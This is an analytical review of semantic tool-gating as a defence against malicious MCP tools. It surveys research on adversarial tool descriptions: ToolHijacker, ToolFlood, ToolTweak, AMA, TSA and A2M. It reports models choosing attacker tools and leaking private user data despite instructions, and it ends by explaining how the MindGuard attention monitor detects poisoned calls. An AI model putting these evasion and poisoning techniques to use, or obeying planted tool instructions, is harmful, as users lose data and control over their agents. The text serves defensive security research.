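Whether this counts as adversarial paraphrase depends on the harm and the provider's intent. A developer who forgot to mention analytics has only written a poor description. If a provider writes an attractive description to collect people's data secretly, the tool meets all four conditions. Hu and colleagues built 5,727 tools with this structure, which they call Trojan malicious tools, by adding malicious functions to real tools. Li, Cui and colleagues, in *Les Dissonances*, also consider malicious tools that provide their advertised function while collecting or corrupting data from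 other tools. They require the agent's output to stay close to what it would have been without the malicious tool, so a user who checks only the answer has little reason to suspect anything.

Annotations do not resolve this case, because a dishonest provider can mark a tool that modifies data as read-only. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), clients should assume that a tool with no annotations may modify data. This default is sensible, but it applies only when the provider leaves the field blank.

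**A malicious tool can match by accident.** An attacker may publish a harmful tool without considering semantic gates, and its description may still resemble some requests. Sadani and Kumar's simulation probably includes examples. They tested 50 poisoned descriptions adapted from Wang and colleagues' work, and the gate let four through. The paper doesn't indicate that anyone had fitted them to the queries.

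An accidental match harms the user as much as a deliberate one, and a defender looking at a single tool may be unable to tell them apart. The distinction matters when estimating how well a gate works. Of 50 descriptions that were apparently not written to pass, four (8%) passed. An attacker who fits the wording to benign queries is trying to raise that rate, so a test on descriptions like these cannot establish how often an adversarial paraphrase would succeed.

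## Why a similarity score cannot vouch for a tool

Sadani and Kumar describe their gate as a "security perimeter" as well as a way to save tokens. An attacker can plant instructions in any tool description that the model reads, so an agent that loads fewer descriptions should be safer. Their argument that the gate stops tool poisoning has three premises:

1. Poisoned text rarely resembles what the user is asking for.
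2. A tool that scores below the threshold never reaches the model.
3. Text that never reaches the model cannot influence it.

This argument concerns payloads in a tool's text. Payloads in a tool's code are simpler, because the middleware blocks every call to a tool outside the active set, so an excluded tool's code cannot run on that turn.

### Does poisoned text rarely resemble the request?

The evidence for this premise is a simulation with 50 poisoned descriptions and accompanying user queries. The gate excluded 46 of the 50. Sadani and Kumar project that this would cut the success rate of tool poisoning from 38% when every schema is loaded to 6%. They did not run a model on the poisoned descriptions. They call the result "a defensive by-product of gating, not a targeted defense".

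It is unclear how the attack success rate fell from 38% to 6%. If removing 92% of the descriptions removed 92% of the successful attacks, the rate would fall to about 3%. A rate of 6% means three successes in 50, so three of the four descriptions that passed would have to succeed. The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the share that passes runs from about 3% to 19%.

More importantly, the gate excludes most tools, whether or not they are poisoned. In the main simulation it promoted about six of 120 tools per turn, and so excluded about 95% of ordinary tools. It excluded 92% of poisoned tools. The two figures come from different queries, so the small gap between them means little, but they give no evidence that the gate excludes poisoned tools more often than ordinary ones.

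A real agent also handles many requests, and a poisoned tool may need to load only once. If a tool had an independent 8% chance of passing on each message, it would have an 81% chance of passing at least once in 20 messages. Messages in a conversation tend to share a topic, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

The descriptions appear to come from *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that MindGuard's developers also used. It contains 1,348 test cases built on 45 real MCP servers. Across 20 model configurations, all now old, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, close to Sadani and Kumar's 38%. An attack counts as successful only if the model misuses a legitimate tool, so the benchmark does not cover payloads in code.

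Many of these descriptions have something in common with the user's request. In 224 cases, the poisoned tool imitates a common function that the user asks for, such as telling the time. Many others mention the kind of request they are meant to affect. The benchmark paper also reports an attempt to move instructions from older benchmarks, where the harmful text arrives in a tool's output, into tool descriptions. Almost none of those attacks worked, which the paper attributes to the lack of any link to a particular kind of request. The off-topic text that a gate excludes most easily may therefore be the least dangerous. If so, the share of descriptions excluded overstates the share of successful attacks prevented.

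The simulation does not test adversarial paraphrase, because the benchmark puts each poisoned tool directly into the model's context, so nobody had a reason to word the descriptions to pass a gate. The relevant evidence comes from experiments with descriptions tuned for retrieval.

### Do excluded tools stay out of the context?

The model still reads summaries of the tools that the gate has excluded, because the summary pool includes them. This pool makes up about two thirds of the tool text that the model reads on an average turn. Sadani and Kumar's statement that an excluded description "never touches the model's attention layers" is true of the full schema but not of the summary.

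How much this matters depends on what the summaries retain. They are much shorter than the definitions, so they may leave out planted instructions. But Sadani and Kumar generate the summaries from the provider's own text, using a program they do not report testing on poisoned definitions. A developer could avoid the problem by writing the summaries by hand or by using a plain retriever with no summary pool, but without the pool the model would have no information about tools the retriever missed.

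### Does similarity predict influence?

A model cannot attend to text outside its context, so the third premise is true for any single turn. It needs a qualification over a longer conversation, because a poisoned schema that the middleware loads for one message can affect the model's reply, and that reply stays in the conversation history after the schema is gone.

Sadani and Kumar go further and treat similarity as a "cheap, embedding-space proxy" for Total Attention Energy (TAE), a sum of squared attention weights that estimates how strongly one part of the context influenced a tool call. From this they infer that the middleware can leave out low-scoring tools without changing the agent's decision. They assume the relationship between similarity and attention but present no measurements of it.

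The research by Wang and colleagues that introduced TAE gives reasons to doubt the assumption. They found that when a poisoned description hijacked a call, the model's attention was strong on the poisoned tool, which it did not call, and unusually weak on the user's query. They also had to correct for attention sinks, tokens that attract a lot of attention despite having little meaning for the task. Attention can therefore be high where similarity to the request is low.

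The assumption that similarity predicts attention also undermines the security argument. If it were perfectly true, an off-topic poisoned description would get almost no attention and the model would ignore it, so excluding it would prevent nothing. The gate protects an agent from an off-topic description only if that description would have influenced the model despite its low similarity. Sadani and Kumar claim that removing a low-scoring tool leaves the decision unchanged and also that removing it stops an attack, but these claims cannot both be true of the same tool.

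The security argument does not need the assumption, because text that the gate leaves out has no influence on the current turn, however similar it is to the request. But an adversarial paraphrase is highly similar to the request, so the gate loads it.

### What filtering does achieve

A defender of the gate can reasonably argue that it can be useful without stopping every attack. On most requests it would keep out the schema of an off-topic tool such as Invariant Labs' poisoned calculator.

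The gate also limits a fitted description to the requests it resembles. Suppose a user makes 1,000 requests, of which 50 are about the weather, and a malicious weather tool passes the gate for 45 of those 50 and no others. Its schema then reaches the model 45 times instead of 1,000, but the user is no safer when asking about the weather.

Gating has another advantage that Sadani and Kumar could have emphasised more. Instructions in a poisoned description usually need a trusted tool to do damage. If the user asks only for a forecast, the gate will probably not promote send_email, in which case the middleware will block any call to it.

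Results for a related defence suggest this restriction can be effective. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) compares several defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. One defence has a language model choose the relevant tools before the agent starts work.

| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed without an attack |
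|---|---|---|
| Repeating the user's request | 25.4% | 82.9% |
| Classifier that looks for injected instructions | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| Language model that selects relevant tools | 6.5% | 69.7% |

Without a defence or an attack, the agent completed 67.1% of tasks, so selecting tools did not make it less useful. The filter uses a language model rather than a similarity score to pick tools, so it is not a semantic gate.

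Filtering has done less well when the harmful text is in the tool descriptions. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that removes tools whose descriptions do not fit the user's task. The tests used a GPT-4o agent with 97 tasks and 76 tools, and poisoned about 40% of the tools in each of four areas, such as banking and travel. The poisoned tools were rarely used, but the attacks aimed to misuse frequently used ones, such as a tool that sends money. The filter and four other existing defences helped somewhat, but attack success remained relatively high.

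A likely reason is that the user's task often requires the sensitive tool. No filter can remove the payment tool from an agent that has to make a payment. Likewise, a request to email Dana tomorrow's weather for New York requires both a weather tool and an email tool, so a semantic gate should load both. If the weather tool is poisoned, its text is then in the context alongside the email tool the attack needs.

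Restricting the available tools also does nothing against instructions that change the details of a legitimate call, such as the recipient of an email. These attacks are the largest category in the MCPTox benchmark, with 725 cases. The restriction doesn't restrain a payload in the code of a tool that the gate has promoted, either.

### Relevance is not trustworthiness

The gate's score compares a user's message with a provider's summary. Neither text contains the tool's code, and neither is reliable evidence of the provider's honesty. Let *q* be the request, *m* a tool's summary and *f* any scoring function that uses only these two texts. If an honest tool and a malicious tool have the same summary, then

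*f*(*q*, *m*(honest)) = *f*(*q*, *m*(malicious)) for every request *q*.

No threshold can separate two equal scores. A better embedding model would not help, because it would still give identical texts identical embeddings. Sadani and Kumar suggest replacing the threshold with a small neural network trained on past requests and the tools that agents used for them. This might improve relevance, but the network would take the same two embeddings as its input, so the two scores would still be equal.

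Systems that retrieve documents have the same weakness. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) notes that a retriever returns documents close to the query "whether or not that document is actually true". The researchers tested an undefended question-answering system with 2.68 million passages, using an earlier attack that plants five documents for each targeted question. The system gave the attacker's answer 79% of the time. The millions of legitimate passages offered little protection because the planted ones were closer to the question.

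A tool's description can misstate what the program does. In their survey of descriptions and code, Shi and colleagues found a tool that is described as providing local weather forecasts but looks up exchange rates. Another is described as converting PDF files locally but uploads them to an external service. Undisclosed side effects made up 24.8% of the mismatches, or about 470 tools. A similarity score would not reveal any of these mismatches, whether careless or deliberate.

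The Model Context Protocol's guidance on annotations proposes asking whether a piece of information has to be trustworthy to be useful. A display title is useful even from an untrusted server, since the worst outcome is a bad title, but a read-only hint is not, because a client might rely on it to skip a confirmation.

A tool description can fall on either side of this distinction, depending on its use. A misleading description usually wastes some tokens and perhaps causes a failed call when it is used to judge relevance, but when it is used to judge safety, the loss can be whatever the payload destroys or steals. Sadani and Kumar have good reasons to use descriptions to judge relevance, but those reasons do not justify using them to judge safety.

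### Why a stricter threshold does not solve the problem

Raising the threshold to 0.40 would probably block some of the four poisoned descriptions, out of 50, that passed at 0.28, since their resemblance to the queries appears to have been accidental. Sadani and Kumar did not report how many would pass at 0.40. At that setting, the gate promoted fewer than four schemas per turn on average instead of about six, and projected task success fell by 6 points.

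Raising the similarity threshold removes the weakest matches first, while an attacker writes a tool's description to match requests closely. Legitimate tools with awkward descriptions are more likely to be excluded. Even at a threshold of 0.28, Sadani and Kumar traced seven of 29 failed tasks to poorly written descriptions, such as those with cryptic names. Rewriting the summaries fixed six of the seven. Reducing *k*, the maximum number of tools, also keeps only the best matches, and cutting it from ten to five was projected to lower task success by 2.8 percentage points.

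Adding a trust rating to the score is a more promising idea, but the details matter. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) examines an agent's memory system that ranks stored memories by a weighted sum of similarity, trust and other factors. Leaving out the other factors, the score is

score = *w*ₛ × similarity + *w*ₜ × trust

where *w*ₛ and *w*ₜ are the weights. An untrusted item can still outrank a trusted one if its advantage in similarity is large enough. Suppose the weights are 0.7 for similarity and 0.1 for trust, and a trusted item leads by 0.5 on trust. That lead is worth only 0.05 points, so an untrusted item that is 0.08 more similar gains 0.056 points and ranks higher. In the system that the paper studied, the trust term was too weak to have any effect with the released settings.

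A condition that a tool must meet regardless of its similarity score avoids this trade-off. Tool Attention's preconditions are already conditions of this kind.

### What preconditions check

Sadani and Kumar claim that preconditions "cannot be bypassed by an adversarial paraphrase." This is correct in a narrow sense, since paraphrasing doesn't change whether the user has signed in. Preconditions can also limit the damage from a poisoned description, because the middleware blocks calls to a trusted email tool until the user signs in.

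However, once the agent's state meets a precondition, that precondition is met for both honest and malicious tools. The examples below are based on those in the paper.

| Precondition | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The user has granted write access to GitHub | The agent has permission to make changes | Whether the tool makes only the changes it describes |
| An earlier search has returned something | The agent has results to work with | What the tool does with those results |
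| The agent has reached the "plan confirmed" stage | The task is ready for the next step | Whether the tool's code follows the plan |

Some of these conditions resist manipulation better than others. A sign-in record normally comes from an authentication system, but whether an earlier search has returned something depends on which tools the model has called, and tool descriptions can influence that choice. A description's wording cannot change the check itself, but it may indirectly affect the state that the middleware checks.

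A precondition also protects only the tools a developer has attached it to. In the paper's published code, the gate applies no preconditions unless the developer supplies a function that checks them. When a new tool arrives from an outside server, someone has to decide which conditions it should meet. If the developer decides by reading the tool's description, the provider's text still influences the outcome.

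In the simulation, preconditions rarely changed what the model received. Removing them added 94 schema tokens per turn, or about one extra schema every four turns. Projected task success fell by 3.6 percentage points without them, so they seem useful for preventing failed calls. Sadani and Kumar did not separately test how preconditions affect poisoned tools.

The mechanism lets a developer add a condition about the provider, such as requiring the tool to come from an approved server. Rewording a tool's description would not get it past that condition, and the condition, unlike a sign-in check, would be relevant to whether the tool should be trusted. But the protection would come from whoever approved the server, not from the similarity score.

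Even a well-chosen precondition applies before the model writes a call, so it cannot take account of the call's contents. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) distinguishes between deciding which tools an agent can use and deciding whether to allow a call with particular values. He examined the public code of LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's agent toolkit, and found that by default all of them restrict the available tools but none checks whether the values in a call are authorised. In his demonstration, LangChain's standard process carried out a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account.

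The middleware in Sadani and Kumar's LangGraph reference implementation does not check those values either. If the user has signed in and the gate has promoted send_email, a message to the wrong recipient goes through just as a message to Dana would.

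## Experiments on descriptions tuned to be selected

A similarity score cannot separate honest tools from malicious ones. Several research groups have partly measured how often an attacker could exploit this weakness. In some experiments, they added an attacker's tool to a library and ran a retriever over it. In others, they showed the tool directly to a model, beside legitimate ones. None of these experiments used Sadani and Kumar's gate.

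Besides the retrieval hit rate, the results include an attack success rate, which is the share of queries for which the model chooses the attacker's tool. The two are related as follows:

attack success rate = retrieval hit rate × P(the model chooses the tool, given that the retriever returned it)

The hit rate matters more for a payload in the tool's text, and the attack success rate for a payload in its code.

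### One entry in a large library

*Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack called ToolHijacker, in which the attacker adds a single tool to a library and tries to get it chosen for one kind of task, such as asking about the weather. The experiments used two libraries, of 199 and 9,650 legitimate tools, with seven tasks per library and 100 differently worded queries per task. For each query, a retriever returned five tools and a model chose one. The attacker had no access to the library, the retriever, the model or the test queries.

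Shi and colleagues tested two variants of the attack. These are the results for the one that worked better on GPT-4o:

| | 199 tools | 9,650 tools |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever returned the malicious tool | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-4o chose the malicious tool | 96% | 85% |
| GPT-4o chose a correct tool when there was no attack | 100% | 98% |

The size of the library offered little protection. With 9,650 legitimate tools and one malicious one, the retriever still returned the malicious tool for nearly every query, and GPT-4o then chose it in about 89% of those cases (85.14 / 95.14). Across eight models and both variants, attack success rates ranged from 70% to 100%. All eight models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence of how a current model would choose.

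Two features of the test probably raised the success rates. The prompt required the model to choose exactly one of the five tools, so the model could not decline or ask the user. Every query also belonged to the task the attacker was targeting, so the hit rates don't apply to all of an agent's traffic.

### Being retrieved is not the same as being chosen

A ToolHijacker description has two parts, one fitted to retrieval and one meant to influence the model's choice. Shi and colleagues tested the parts separately on one task from the smaller library, again with GPT-4o:

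| Text in the description | Retrieved | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 100% | 99% |
| Retrieval part only | 100% | 5% |
| Selection part only | 65% | 63% |

The retrieval part alone is the closest these experiments come to a plain adversarial paraphrase. The retriever returned it every time, but GPT-4o almost never chose it. Random choice among five tools would have selected it 20% of the time, so GPT-4o clearly favored the legitimate tools. With the other variant of the attack, the retriever again returned the retrieval part alone for every query, and GPT-4o never chose it.

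Each task in this library has four or five suitable legitimate tools, and a malicious tool might do better with fewer good alternatives. Even so, the result suggests that resembling the request gets a tool loaded but doesn't make a model prefer it. A payload in the tool's code would have run for about 5% of these queries, while the model would have read a payload in the tool's description for all of them.

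The selection part of ToolHijacker is a prompt injection, and *Spoofing the Toolbox* describes its instructions as conspicuous. The full attack combines adversarial paraphrase with a form of tool poisoning, so its headline rates overstate what a fitted description can achieve by itself.

On the same task, Shi and colleagues found that the retriever returned the malicious tool for every query when *k* exceeded 3, and still did so for 89% of queries when they reduced *k* to 1. On that 89%, the malicious tool scored higher than every legitimate tool in the library, so a semantic gate with a minimum score could not have excluded it without excluding all the others.

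The same experiments give Sadani and Kumar's argument some support. Shi and colleagues tried five older attacks whose descriptions contained instructions for the model but were not fitted to the queries. GPT-4o chose those tools for 0.4% to 32% of queries, depending on the attack and the library. Shi and colleagues attribute the low rates to retrieval, since a retriever seldom returns text unrelated to the request. Retrieval does seem to filter out careless attacks, but it did very little against descriptions fitted to the task.

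### Flooding the results

A single entry can fill only one of the *k* retrieved places. In ToolFlood, which Jawad and Brunel published in March 2026 and have since revised, the attacker adds enough entries to fill all of them.

Jawad and Brunel used a library of 11,759 tools and ten kinds of task, with *k* set to 5. For each kind, they built the flood from 100 queries and tested it on 50 others. An average of 145 malicious entries, or 1.2% of the library, filled all five places for 91% of the test queries. The three models they tested chose an attacker's tool for 95% to 96% of queries, slightly more than 91%, because a model can also choose an attacker's tool when legitimate ones are present.

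A control test shows that the wording mattered far more than the number of entries. Jawad and Brunel added 200 entries in the normal format without fitting them to the queries. These never filled all five places, and the models chose one of them for at most 1% of queries. Fitted entries, by contrast, had an effect even in small numbers:

| Entries added | All five places filled | GPT-4o-mini chose an attacker's tool |
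|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31% | 64% |
| 10 | 61% | 81% |
| 25 | 81% | 93% |

Flooding makes the model's judgement much less important. A model that receives only the attacker's tools can refuse to call any of them but cannot pick a better one. This probably explains why success rates differed by less than two percentage points between GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini. With ToolHijacker, where legitimate tools were still available, success rates for the same variant ranged from 78% to 93% across eight models on the larger library.

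An attacker who puts the payload in a tool's description has less reason to flood the results, because loading one such description is enough to put the payload in the context. Flooding mainly helps when the model has to call the attacker's tool, or when the attacker wants to push useful tools out of the results. Jawad and Brunel tested flooding to push out useful tools, using entries that did nothing. A user is likely to notice when an agent suddenly cannot complete ordinary tasks.

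The two attacks also respond differently to *k*. When Jawad and Brunel tested a flood built for five places on a system that retrieved ten, the share of queries with every place filled fell from 82% to 52%, because the larger *k* made it harder to hide the legitimate tools. But retrieving more tools raised the hit rate for ToolHijacker's single entry. Sadani and Kumar's recommended *k* of 8 to 12 would therefore give some protection against flooding but make it easier for one fitted description to be retrieved.

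Attackers may not know which embedding model a system uses, so Jawad and Brunel also tested whether floods built with one model also work against others. They built floods of 30 entries using one of two embedding models and tried them on three retrievers. Depending on the pair, the floods filled every place for 69% to 87% of queries, and GPT-4o-mini chose an attacker's tool for 89% to 96%. One of the retrievers had been trained specifically to match queries with tools, and it was only slightly more resistant than the other two.

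Floods built with the small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which Tool Attention also uses, did at least as well as those built with a much larger model. In this test, however, the attacker used MiniLM as a substitute for the real retriever, and none of the attacked systems ran it.

### Competing for the model's choice

Two other attacks from 2025 skip retrieval and concern only the model's choice. In *ToolTweak*, the attacker is a provider whose tool competes with four others that do the same job. *ToolTweak* covers ten tasks, such as weather forecasts and email validation, with 100 queries for each. Before the attack, each tool's average share was close to the 20% that one would expect. Changing the target's name and description raised its share on all six models:

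| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20% | 82% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 19% | 74% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 20% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 19% | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 34% |

The second column of results somewhat overstates the attack's strength because it reports the best of up to ten rounds of rewriting. The effect also depended partly on which model read the description. DeepSeek Chat chose the target about 60% of the time on average when other models had written the description, while Gemini and Llama typically chose it 20% to 40% of the time.

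For a much simpler comparison in the same experiments, the researchers added identical praise to the end of every target's description. This did better than the tuned wording on five of the six models and reached 89% on Grok 3 Mini. Because the praise was the same for weather tools and email tools, it cannot have worked by matching the user's request more closely.

The Attractive Metadata Attack (AMA) puts a malicious tool into longer tasks in which an agent may call several tools. *Attractive Metadata Attack* (Mo, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on four models in ten simulated areas of work, including finance and IT operations. When the attacker knew the area and its usual tools, the agents called the malicious tool in 81% to 96% of cases. They still completed 86% to nearly 100% of the tasks, so a user who looked only at the outcome would have had little reason for concern.

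Without knowledge of the area, the success rate fell sharply on some models, to 39% on Qwen 2.5 32B and 23% on GPT-4o-mini, but it was still 83% on Gemma 3 27B and 77% on Llama 3.3 70B. This fits the idea that an attacker benefits from writing for particular benign queries, although AMA tuned all of the tool's metadata, not just its resemblance to requests.

A success in AMA also means something different from a success in ToolHijacker. In ToolHijacker, the model chooses only one tool, so choosing the malicious tool means rejecting the legitimate ones. An AMA agent can call both the malicious tool and a legitimate one in the same task. The attack success rates in the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

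Neither study tested whether a retriever would return its descriptions, and *ToolTweak* leaves retrieval to future work. Jawad and Brunel later ran both attacks through a retriever on the library of 199 tools. With ten malicious entries, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini chose one of them for 77% to 79% of queries with AMA and 72% to 75% with ToolTweak. Descriptions written to make a model choose them were evidently good enough to be retrieved as well. But ten entries are a sizeable share of a library that small, so the test doesn't establish how one such entry would fare among thousands.

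### Tests on newer models

These attacks still work on newer models. In October 2026, *Spoofing the Toolbox* reported a new attack, TSA, and new tests of ToolHijacker and AMA. The researchers prepared the descriptions with Llama 3.3 70B, then tested them on models not used to prepare them, including GPT-5 (2025) and Qwen3.8-27B (2026). They gave each model ten tools directly, with no retrieval step. The ranges below cover two benchmarks.

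| Attack | GPT-5 chose the malicious tool | Qwen3.8-27B chose the malicious tool |
|---|---|---|
| ToolHijacker | 81% to 89% | 62% to 72% |
| AMA | 64% to 67% | 51% to 74% |
| TSA | 90% to 92% | 75% |

GPT-5 was no safer than the older models. On the benchmark both tests used, ToolHijacker succeeded slightly more often on GPT-5 than on Llama 3.3 70B, the model the descriptions were prepared for. TSA is closer to adversarial paraphrase than ToolHijacker is, because its descriptions are meant to read like those of ordinary tools. Its success suggests that a description can get a model to choose a tool without using obvious commands.

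When Llama 3.3 70B was given 20 tools instead of 10, TSA's success rate fell from about 88% to 80%, and the other attacks also became less successful. A gate shortens the list given to the model, so a malicious tool that passes the gate may face fewer competitors than it would without one. The effect was modest in this test, and models also choose less accurately from longer lists, so this result is not a good reason to load every tool.

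A November 2026 study of provider misbinding supports a more cautious conclusion. Anbiaee and colleagues showed five models a legitimate tool for fetching a dataset and an attacker's tool. They varied the name, description and schema of the attacker's tool, and ran 50 trials of each combination on each model. A compatible schema accepts the same inputs as the legitimate tool. The table gives the share of trials in which the model chose the attacker's tool.

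| Attacker's tool | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.7 Max | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied description and compatible schema, unrelated name | 22% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Copied description and name, incompatible schema | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Copied description, name and compatible schema | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84% | 6% |

A perfectly fitting description had almost no effect by itself. Four of the five models always chose the legitimate tool when the attacker copied only that tool's description and inputs, and this held when Anbiaee and colleagues repeated the test with five different names and 250 trials per model. However, the names had nothing to do with fetching data, so the attacker's tool was an odd match for the task. The study did not test a new name that suited the task, so it probably understates how well an ordinary adversarial paraphrase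 would work.

Adding claims of official approval to the description had a larger effect. When the attacker's tool had these claims, an unrelated name and a compatible schema, GPT-5.4 chose it in 4% of trials, Qwen3.7 Max in 20%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 42% and DeepSeek V3 in 50%. Claude Sonnet 5 never chose it, but asked for clarification in 22% of trials.

Something other than the text, such as the order of the tools, probably caused the 100% results, because the two tools had the same name, description and inputs. A model choosing between them at random would pick the attacker's tool half the time. The results still matter for a semantic gate, which would normally give the two tools equal scores and could easily load both.

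Claude Sonnet 5 behaved quite differently from the other models in that condition. It asked for clarification in 94% of trials and chose the attacker's tool in the other 6%. Asking is much safer than silently choosing the wrong tool, but it leaves the user to work out which provider is genuine. ToolHijacker's test did not allow models to ask for clarification, so some of the difference between the old and new results may come from test design rather than progress in the models.

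Models also differed in a test of planted instructions. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested attacks on WebMCP, which lets websites offer tools to AI agents. One attack placed an instruction to the model inside a very long tool description. It succeeded in 72% of runs with a Gemini model and 35% with GPT-5.4, while a Claude model finished the legitimate task in all 40 runs without calling the malicious tool. This was tool poisoning, and the description was not fitted to a retriever, but the results are another reason not to apply one model's success rate to others.

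### From a call to actual harm

Most of these studies stop when the model chooses the attacker's tool. *Spoofing the Toolbox*, for example, used no working malicious tools. Hu and colleagues observed in February 2026 that earlier research had focused on getting malicious tools installed and selected and largely neglected the harmful code itself.

AMA is a partial exception. Mo and colleagues gave each agent an invented user profile with details such as a name, address and phone number, and told it in the system prompt not to disclose them. They measured how much of this information the agent passed to the malicious tool. When the attacker knew the area of work, the four models' leakage scores were between 81% and 95%, almost the same as the rates at which they called the tool, so agents that called the tool almost always leaked the data.

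Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A2M*, found a much larger gap. Their malicious tools return output that contains instructions, so the attack succeeds only if the model calls the tool and then follows the instructions. They used tasks from a benchmark with 527 tools on 70 MCP servers. They developed the attack against GLM-4.6 and then tried it unchanged on four other models, including GPT-5.

| Attacker's aim | GLM-4.6 called the tool | Attack succeeded | GPT-5 called the tool | Attack succeeded |
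|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal information | 95% | 66% | 65% | 0% |
| Make unauthorised changes to the user's system | 98% | 64% | 74% | 0% |
| Derail the agent's reasoning | 100% | 93% | 68% | 22% |

A fourth attack was meant to raise the user's costs by making the agent process more text. It multiplied costs by 32 on GLM-4.6 but only by 2 on GPT-5, even though GPT-5 called the tool in 76% of tasks. In general, the attacks' ability to attract calls carried over to other models much better than their ability to cause harm.

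The zero success rates against GPT-5 are encouraging but don't prove that it is immune. The percentages imply about 40 tasks for each aim, and with so few tasks, a true success rate of up to about 8% could plausibly produce no successes. Li and colleagues also did not adapt the attack to GPT-5. When they adapted it to GLM-4.6, theft succeeded in about two thirds of tasks.

The zeros also cover only one route to harm, in which the model follows malicious instructions in the tool's output. GPT-5 did not follow those instructions, but it did call the tool in 65% to 76% of tasks. If the tool's own code deletes files or records the data it receives, the call alone can cause harm, depending on the limits the system places on the code.

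AMA's high leakage rates are compatible with GPT-5's resistance to theft. The AMA agents only had to fill in a tool's inputs, which is a normal part of calling it. In A2M, the agent had to call a tool and then follow instructions in its output to take extra steps. The AMA models were also older and mostly smaller, so we can't tell from these two studies how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the task.

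### What remains untested

None of these studies tested the Tool Attention gate. ToolHijacker and ToolFlood come closest, but both used retrievers that always return the *k* best matches. Tool Attention adds a threshold and preconditions, and it scores a shortened summary instead of the provider's full description. Sadani and Kumar's summary-writing program could remove some of an attacker's wording, or it could keep the parts that resemble users' requests, since it is meant to produce text that resembles them.

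Sadani and Kumar's similarity threshold of 0.28 looks easy to pass. By default, Jawad and Brunel counted a flood entry as matching a query only if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. Every entry in the floods built with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the embedding model that Tool Attention uses, therefore reached that score for at least one query. If the summaries preserved the entries' wording, they would probably score well above 0.28.

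The experiments also used fixed benchmark libraries, not live registries. In a real attack, someone has to publish the tool, avoid removal and get it into an agent's catalogue before any retriever can return it. Jawad and Brunel acknowledge that their tests do not fully capture reviews, publishing limits and reports of abuse. Their queries came from ten chosen tasks, while real users ask for many things that an attacker has not anticipated. Success rates per query in a benchmark therefore do not estimate how many real users would be affected.

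The newest models in these studies include GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.7 Max and Qwen3.8-27B. None of the studies tested Claude Fable 5.2 or other frontier models from late 2026. The newer results are mixed. GPT-5 often chose malicious tools, while Claude Sonnet 5 usually asked for clarification, so it would be unwise to assume the latest models are either safe or vulnerable.

No study here followed one fitted description from retrieval to harm. ToolHijacker measured retrieval and selection, while AMA and A2M measured calls and harm. Multiplying a hit rate from one study by a harm rate from another would not give a meaningful estimate, because the studies used different descriptions, tasks and models.

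## How the proposed attention monitor works

MindGuard, the monitor Sadani and Kumar recommend against adversarial paraphrase, is useful when the gate has let a malicious tool through. It runs after the model writes a call and before the client sends it, so it can still block the call.

Wang and colleagues built MindGuard to detect tool poisoning. In one case, a user asks for a new directory and the agent reads a private key instead. A log of calls would not show whether the user's request or another tool's description caused this. MindGuard looks for the cause in the model's attention, which normally only the model's operator can read.

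### Attention in normal and poisoned calls

MindGuard relies on a difference that Wang and colleagues observed between normal and poisoned tool calls. In a normal call to a tool that lists a directory, the model attended mostly to the user's query and that tool's description, and very little to an unrelated tool named CommonTool. In a poisoned call, instructions in CommonTool's description led the model to call a file-reading tool. The model attended strongly to both tools and only weakly to the user's query.

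Because CommonTool contained the planted instructions, the unusual attention to it can both reveal the attack and identify its source.

Sadani and Kumar write that this research found a strong correlation between attention to a schema and its "causal influence" on tool calls. Wang and colleagues are more careful, acknowledging that attention "is not strictly causal". They compared attention in calls that they had already labelled as poisoned or normal. They treat attention as a practical signal, as other researchers have done to detect jailbreaks and false statements by models.

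### Marking the parts of the context

MindGuard first divides the text into parts by matching text patterns. The input parts are the user's query, each tool's description and parameters, and the result of each earlier tool call. The output parts are the name of the tool the model has selected and the argument values it has filled in. MindGuard records which tokens each part covers, such as tokens 10 to 25 for the first tool.

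The output part for the name includes everything from the start of the model's answer, after any reasoning, up to the name. Wang and colleagues see these opening tokens as a summary of how the model reached its choice.

Wang and colleagues measure attention for the tool name and the arguments separately because the two produce different patterns. A model often copies an argument, such as a file path, from its context, which produces strong attention to a few tokens. Its attention when choosing a tool is weaker and more spread out, so a combined measurement could hide it. When they merged the two parts, average precision, a measure of detection quality, fell by 7% on the small open model Qwen3-8B.

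### Removing attention sinks

Attention sinks are tokens that receive attention from nearly everything the model writes, even though they carry little meaning. A sink inside a tool's description would therefore make the tool look influential when it was not.

MindGuard filters out sinks in three steps. It starts with one table of attention weights for each layer of the model, in which the rows are output tokens and the columns are input tokens. It adds these tables together, giving the most weight to the middle layers:

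*A* = Σₗ exp(−(*l* − *L*/2)² / 2σ²) × *A*ₗ

Here *A*ₗ is the table for layer *l*, *L* is the number of layers, and σ controls how quickly the weights fall towards the first and last layers. Wang and colleagues give the middle layers the most weight because earlier research suggests that these layers do most of the processing of meaning.

Next, the software picks the 80 input tokens that receive the most attention in total. Some of them may be important words, so it checks how evenly the attention to each one is spread across the output. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of a token's attention that comes from output token *i*, and *n* the number of output tokens. The normalised entropy is

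*H* = −(Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ) / log *n*

*H* is 1 when every output token contributes equally and 0 when all the attention comes from a single output token. MindGuard removes the token if *H* is above 0.85.

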